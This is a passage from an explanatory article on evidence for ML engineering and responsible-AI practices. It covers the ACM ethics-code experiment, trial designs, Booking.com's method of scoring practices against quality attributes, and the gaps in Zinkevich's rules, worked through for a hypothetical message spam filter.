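|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

By contrast, 58% of respondents had involved typical users. The most common reason for consulting anyone was to understand their needs, while 11% wanted to give affected people a say. Most consultation consisted of prototype or usability tests, which come too late to change a system's purpose. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective together with its users or other people it would affect. One interviewee felt under pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

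The researchers also found no significant evidence that companies involved a group more when they expected to affect it. But 4% of 130 is only about five people, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. The gaps in the table are clear without this result. By these figures, the spam filter's designers would probably never contact the clinic or the patient whose reminder the filter blocks.

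### An experiment on a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading a code of ethics changes what software developers decide. The ACM, a large professional association for computing, describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, mostly based on real cases. They told about half of each group, chosen at random, that their imaginary employer was built on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards.

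The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions only when they detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

The experiment is too small to rule out a moderate effect. For a decision that splits people evenly, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 19 percentage points for professionals and 25 for students. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, which may have narrowed the gap. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and in several of them a code reduced unethical decisions. In a statement from NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill still called it admirable to keep a robust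 code up to date.

Knowing about the real Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The study didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so students who followed the news may have differed in other ways. It would still take the filter's team little effort to attach a real incident to each of its rules, as Zinkevich often does.

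The ACM code is a list of general principles, so the result applies more to documents like Google's AI principles than to the engineering rules. An engineering rule can be enforced with an automatic limit, which rejects a bad model even if no one has read the reason for the limit.

### Why a team might follow the rules anyway

The rules may still be useful even though the evidence of their benefit is weak, and some hardly need a trial. Engineers can feed the filter an impossible account age and confirm within a minute that its schema rejects it. The only uncertainty is how often such faults happen and how much harm they do.

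A rough calculation is often enough. Suppose the filter's schema takes 16 hours to write and 10 hours a year to maintain, or 46 hours over three years. A participant in Leest and colleagues' focus groups described two busy weeks of tracing a fault, which is 80 hours for one engineer. Even without counting lost messages, the schema saves time on average if it has a better than 58% chance of preventing one such search in three years.

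By the same reasoning, practices that take a lot of time need stronger evidence. Having a second person review every label would take the messaging company about 10,000 hours a year. A plausible story about how this might help is not enough to justify that time, so the company should first have a second person review a sample of a few hundred labels and count the errors they catch.

Many rules also began as responses to real failures. The check on a table's age, for instance, addresses a fault that Google Play had. Teams' own accounts provide some further evidence that the rules help. Several Google teams found gaps by going through the ML Test Score, and practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review credited Google's *People + AI Guidebook* with revealing risks they had overlooked. These accounts are one-sided, though, because people remember the faults a check caught better than the time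 they lost to its false alarms.

None of this establishes which practices a team should adopt first. A team that can adopt only five of the 45 practices in the SE4ML catalogue needs to know which five help most, and nobody has measured that.

### What would settle the question

A convincing trial would assign practices to teams at random and measure something other than the teams' opinions. For example, a large company that builds an automatic check for training-serving skew into its shared platform could switch it on for a random half of its teams now and for the others a year later.

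The company would have to choose the outcome carefully, because teams that have a good check will report more faults even if their users suffer fewer. People outside the teams should therefore measure harm in the same way for both groups, for instance by labelling a random sample of live predictions every month. They could also plant the same fault in every system, in a logged feature that no live decision uses, and record how long each team takes to notice it. They should record the hours teams spend on the check as well.

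Such a trial needs many teams. If 50% of teams without the check have a serious incident in a year, and the check cuts this to 25%, the trial needs about 58 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the check cuts it only to 40%, the trial needs nearly 390 in each group. Few companies have that many teams, so several companies would have to cooperate, or the trial would have to use a more sensitive measure, such as the number of days a fault goes unnoticed.

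A smaller experiment could test responsible-AI guidelines. Researchers could give pairs of engineers a week to build a filter from the same set of messages. The set would be chosen so that an ordinary model trained on it blocks too many messages in one language. Half of the pairs would also get a guideline such as Microsoft's Goal F1. The researchers would compare the finished filters on messages the engineers had not seen. Unlike the ACM experiment, this would measure what people build instead of what they say they would do.

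Companies may also create natural experiments without meaning to. If a company moves its teams to a platform with built-in checks, in an order set by when their old servers are due for replacement, it can compare teams that moved early with similar teams still waiting. New laws are less useful because, as Deng and colleagues found, companies start preparing before a law takes effect, which makes it harder to compare outcomes before and after. Researchers could instead compare products just inside and just outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category, but companies may redesign or redescribe a product to keep it outside, and the companies that do this are unlikely to be typical.

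## Finding what a rule set leaves out

Trials like these would take years, but a team can check without an experiment whether its chosen rules leave out something it cares about. It needs a list of the qualities a good system should have, drawn up separately from the rules. It then notes which qualities each rule would improve and looks for those that few or no rules would improve.

In *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues turned this check into a calculation. They work at Booking.com, a travel site with hundreds of machine learning systems, and wanted to know which practices its teams should adopt first.

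### Scoring practices against qualities

Chouliaras and colleagues began with general lists of software quality attributes, kept those that matter for machine learning, and added some, such as fairness. Their list has 29 attributes in seven groups.

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Utility | Accuracy, effectiveness, responsiveness, reusability |
| Economy | Cost-effectiveness, efficiency |
| Robustness | Availability, resilience, adaptability, scalability |
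| Modifiability | Extensibility, maintainability, modularity, testability |
| Readiness for production | Deployability, repeatability, operability, monitoring |
| Comprehensibility | Discoverability, readability, traceability, understandability, usability, debuggability |
| Responsibility | Explainability, fairness, ownership, compliance with standards, vulnerability |

Most of these terms have their everyday meaning. Operability is how well people can control a live system, for example by switching it off or going back to an earlier version. Discoverability is how easily someone in the company can find out that the system exists.

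Next, 25 of the company's engineers and scientists each named the three practices they found most useful, which produced a list of 41. Thirteen practitioners attended a workshop on the attributes, took a quiz, and scored every practice against every attribute, giving 1,189 scores each. The possible scores were 0 (irrelevant to the attribute), 1 (contributes weakly), 2 (contributes), 3 (contributes strongly), and 4 (addresses the attribute). The researchers used the median score for each pair of practice and attribute.

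The researchers converted the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 1, 2, 6 and 24 points so that four weak contributions wouldn't count as much as one practice that deals with the whole problem. An attribute counts as covered once it has 24 points. One practice with a score of 4 is enough, and so are four with a score of 3.

The total for a set of practices X is

f(X) = Σ w(c) × min(24, Σ u(p, c)).

u(p, c) is the number of points that practice p earns for attribute c. The inner sum adds these points across every practice in the set, and the minimum caps each attribute's total at 24. The outer sum adds the capped totals after multiplying each by a weight w(c) between 0 and 1, which is higher for attributes that matter more to the company.

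For understandability, the practitioners gave documentation a 4, code review a 3 and error analysis a 3. These scores convert to 24 + 6 + 6 = 36 points, which the formula caps at 24, so the attribute is covered. Logging, data versioning and alerting scored 2, 1 and 0, which convert to 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points out of 24, so a system built with only those three practices would be hard for newcomers to understand.

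### Choosing a small set

A team that can adopt only a few practices wants the set with the highest total, but checking every set soon becomes impractical. There are 10,660 ways to choose three practices from 41, about 1.1 billion ways to choose ten, and roughly 10²³ ways to choose 24 from 101.

Chouliaras and colleagues use a greedy method instead. They first pick the practice that adds the most points, then repeatedly pick the one that adds the most to those already chosen. Choosing 24 practices from 101 this way takes about 2,150 comparisons.

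This works because the cap creates diminishing returns. Documentation adds 24 points to understandability if the team picks it first, but only 12 if the team already has code review and error analysis. A practice never adds more to a set of practices than it would add to a part of that set.

Suppose the team may pick B practices, and the best possible set would score G points more than its current one. Adding every practice in that best set would gain at least G points. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each practice separately sum to at least G, so at least one of them closes at least 1/B of the gap. The greedy pick does at least as well. After B picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)ᴮ of the best possible score, which is less than 37%. The greedy method therefore gets at least 63% of the best score, and at least 70% when B is 3. Chouliaras and colleagues found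 that in practice it rarely missed the best set.

In the code printed with the paper, a practice gets its full points for any attribute below 24, even if the attribute needs only one more point, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to that version. A team that writes its own code should count only the points an attribute still needs.

### What the published sets cover

Two raters scored the practices in three outside sets: the SE4ML catalogue, the ML Test Score, and seven practices from Amershi and colleagues' study of Microsoft.

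| Set | Practices | Attributes covered, out of 29 | Weakest areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE4ML | 45 | 25 | Scalability, discoverability, operability, responsiveness |
| ML Test Score | 28 | 17 | Ownership, discoverability, readability |
| Microsoft | 7 | 9 | Comprehensibility |
| All three, without duplicates | 76 | 28 | Discoverability |

The sets complement one another. No single set covers scalability, but the combined sets do. Even together, the 76 practices don't cover discoverability, so a team could follow all of them and still build a second spam filter because it didn't know about the first.

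The ML Test Score's 17 partly reflects its scope, since Breck and colleagues left out the ordinary software practices that make code readable.

Booking.com's own 41 practices covered 22 attributes. To cover three of the attributes they missed, the company added a security inspection, speed requirements, and a rule that teams enter each system in a searchable registry.

Chouliaras and colleagues also combined the outside sets with the company's original practices and removed duplicates, leaving 101 practices. Five well-chosen practices covered almost 40% of the attributes, ten covered 70%, and 24 covered 96% (28 of 29). The other 77 covered no additional attributes. Thirteen of the 24 came from SE4ML, five from the ML Test Score, five from Booking.com and one from Microsoft. The 24 include versioning data and models, monitoring live models, testing feature code, and giving every system an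 owner.

### How far to trust the scores

The 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 24 practices don't include comparing errors between groups of users, securing the system, rolling back a model or checking for training-serving skew. Only one attribute stayed below 24 points, so the points for fairness and vulnerability presumably came from broader practices, such as risk assessments and outside audits. The messaging company could adopt all 24 practices and still not know that its filter blocks more messages in one language than in another.

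Chouliaras and colleagues count a quality as fully covered if one practice strongly supports it. They acknowledge that their threshold of 24 points is rather low. By their method, documentation that nobody has updated for two years still covers understandability.

The results also depend heavily on whether a practice is rated 3 or 4, because a 3 converts to 6 points and a 4 to 24. If one rater gives a practice a 3 and the other a 4, the average of 3.5 converts to 15 points, and the attribute stays uncovered unless other practices add enough points. The two raters gave the same score 63.5% of the time and were within one level of each other 94.5% of the time, but the second figure counts a 3 and a 4 as agreement.

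The researchers tested the method by randomly shifting scores by up to one level. The order of the attributes by total points barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.94. Random scoring errors matter little because they average out over many practices. The test can't detect a bias that both raters share, and it doesn't show whether the same 24 practices would still rank highest.

A deeper problem is that Chouliaras and colleagues checked whether their list of attributes was complete by confirming that each of a set of published practices related to at least one attribute. This check can't find a problem that every published set ignores. The list includes nothing about privacy or retiring a system, for example. It also leaves out data quality, but on purpose, because a separate standard covers it.

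The gaps a team finds in a rule set depend partly on which list of attributes it checks against, so it should use at least two. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* provides a second list. It extracts 163 attributes from three ISO standards, Booking.com's list and an academic study, merges duplicates into 80 groups, and ends up with 30 attributes that developers can test on a machine learning component by itself. These include privacy and risks to health and safety, but not discoverability, the one attribute that none of the three published rule sets covers.

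Both lists also fit agents poorly. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) extends an ISO quality standard to cover agents. Its additions include autonomy, which depends on how often an agent has to ask its user for information, and consistency between outputs for the same prompt. An appeals agent that grants an appeal on Monday and rejects the same one on Tuesday fails on consistency, which has no clear place among Booking.com's 29 attributes. Jouneaux and Cabot say that some of their characteristics, such as creativity, have no precise metric yet.

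Booking.com has since moved from scoring practices to checking systems. Its 2025 *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* reduces the list to 25 attributes and gives each a requirement that reviewers can verify. Full marks for testability, for example, require tests that cover at least 80% of the code. Systems that matter more to the business have to meet more of the requirements. These checks show whether a team has done the work, but a requirement can still be too narrow. The vulnerability requirement is to filter bots out of the input data, which wouldn't protect a spam filter from human spammers who report legitimate messages.

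Quality scores at the company rose after it introduced these checks, as expected, because the score measures how many of the requirements a system meets. Chouliaras and colleagues did not compare their method with simpler ones, such as adopting the most popular practices first, and left that for later work. Their method is a sensible way to find gaps, but nobody has shown that the sets of practices it selects lead to better products.

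### Counting Zinkevich's rules

Chouliaras and colleagues didn't score Zinkevich's 43 rules. A cruder way to find gaps is to count how many rules serve each task. The count below is new, and it assigns each of Zinkevich's rules and each of the 28 tests in the ML Test Score to the one task it mainly serves.

| Task | Zinkevich's rules | Rules | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use machine learning and what to optimise | 1–3, 12, 13, 15, 25, 27, 38, 39, 42 | 11 | 1 |
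| Choosing a type of model | 4, 14, 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Preparing data and features | 6, 7, 11, 16–22, 26, 30, 34, 41, 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Testing before release | 5, 9, 23, 24, 33 | 5 | 7 |
| Releasing, serving and monitoring | 8, 10, 28, 29, 31, 32, 35–37 | 9 | 10 |
| Fairness | None | 0 | 1 |
| Privacy | None | 0 | 1 |
| Security | None | 0 | 0 |
| Accountability | None | 0 | 0 |
| Retirement | None | 0 | 0 |

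The last four rules are the hardest to place. Rule 40 is to keep ensembles simple by giving a model that combines other models' scores no other input. Rule 41 is to look for new kinds of information once improvements to existing features stop helping. Rule 42 is really about the objective. It is a warning that clicks and similar metrics measure popularity, so a model trained on them may give little weight to diversity or personal taste. Rule 43 is that people tend to have the same friends across products but not the same interests, which matters when a team borrows features from another product.

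Other assignments are also debatable. Rule 34, on leaving some traffic unfiltered, could go under monitoring, and Rule 25, on judging a model by what the product does with its predictions, could go under testing. Moving them would change some totals by one, but the totals of zero would stay at zero.

Zinkevich touches on the missing subjects in passing. Rule 5 mentions privacy, Rule 15 compares spam filtering to a war, and Rule 22 covers retiring features but not models. Rule 11 assigns owners to features, but no rule makes anyone answerable for the system's decisions. Rule 23 comes closest to fairness by suggesting that an all-male team invent a 35-year-old female user and look at the results she would get. But Rule 20 uses a combination of sex and country as an example feature, without warning when that might be unfair or illegal.

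The ML Test Score covers slightly more than Zinkevich's rules. It has tests for inclusion and privacy, and it also tests for the ability to roll back a model, which Zinkevich's rules don't cover.

A count measures how much attention a subject gets, but not how good the advice is. One good fairness test is more useful than five vague ones. The count can also overstate a rule set's coverage, since four of Zinkevich's 15 rules on data and features mainly suit linear models.

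### Choosing rules for the message filter

The filter's team could combine the two methods as follows.

1. It lists the qualities it cares about, starting with Booking.com's 29 and adding privacy, data quality and retirement.
2. It gives each quality a weight between 0 and 1. People outside engineering should take part. In a survey of 22 practitioners for *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, the responsible-AI attributes had the most mixed ratings and the most votes for "not important".
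3. Two people score the candidate practices separately and discuss every case where one gave a 3 and the other a 4.
4. The team repeatedly picks the practice that adds the most weighted points, until it runs out of time or money. If the practices differ a lot in cost, it can compare points per hour of work.
5. For any quality where failure could seriously harm someone, it adds a practice that measures that quality directly, whatever the points say.
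6. It fills the remaining gaps from other sources.

The weights can change which practices a team chooses. Suppose the team is choosing three of four practices and gives monitoring and fairness a weight of 1 each, operability 0.8 and reusability 0.1. The points are invented.

| Practice | Monitoring | Fairness | Operability | Reusability | Total, equal weights | Total, filter's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
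| Write modular code | 0 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 30 | 7.2 |
| Monitor the live filter | 24 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 27 | 26.6 |
| Compare errors by language | 2 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Practise rolling back | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 19.2 |

With equal weights, the team picks modular code first, then monitoring, then the comparison by language, and never practises rolling back. With its own weights, it picks monitoring first. The comparison by language comes second and adds 23 points, because monitoring has already earned one of the 24 points for fairness. Practising rolling back comes third, adding 17.6 points, and modular code drops out. Chouliaras and colleagues used equal weights to pick the top three of Booking.com's practices, and modular code was one of them. That choice may suit a company with hundreds of systems that share code, but the messaging company has only one filter.

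Most of the remaining gaps are those found by counting Zinkevich's rules. SE-ML's current catalogue fills several of them, and other documents fill the rest.

| Gap | What the team could add | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Limits on the difference in wrongly blocked messages between languages | Microsoft's Goal F1; SE-ML's practice on subgroup bias |
| Privacy | A test that deleted messages leave the training data | The ML Test Score |
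| Security | Signed weights and a limit on spam reports from one account | NIST's secure development profile |
| Accountability | An audit trail and a safe way for staff to raise concerns | SE-ML |
| People outside the service | A list of clinics, patients and others whom the filter could harm | Microsoft's impact assessment |
| Retirement | A yearly comparison with the hand-written rules | Booking.com's maturity framework; ISO's disposal process |

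The last row could save the company money. Booking.com compared live systems that had no retraining schedule with cheap, simple alternatives, which in most cases did no worse. It also tested old systems with no clear owner against a simple benchmark. As a result, it cleaned up dozens of systems that people had believed were valuable, and business results improved in some of these experiments. The messaging company could run its hand-written rules on a small random share of traffic for a month each year. If they stop nearly as much spam as the filter without blocking more legitimate messages, the team should retrain the filter or switch it off.
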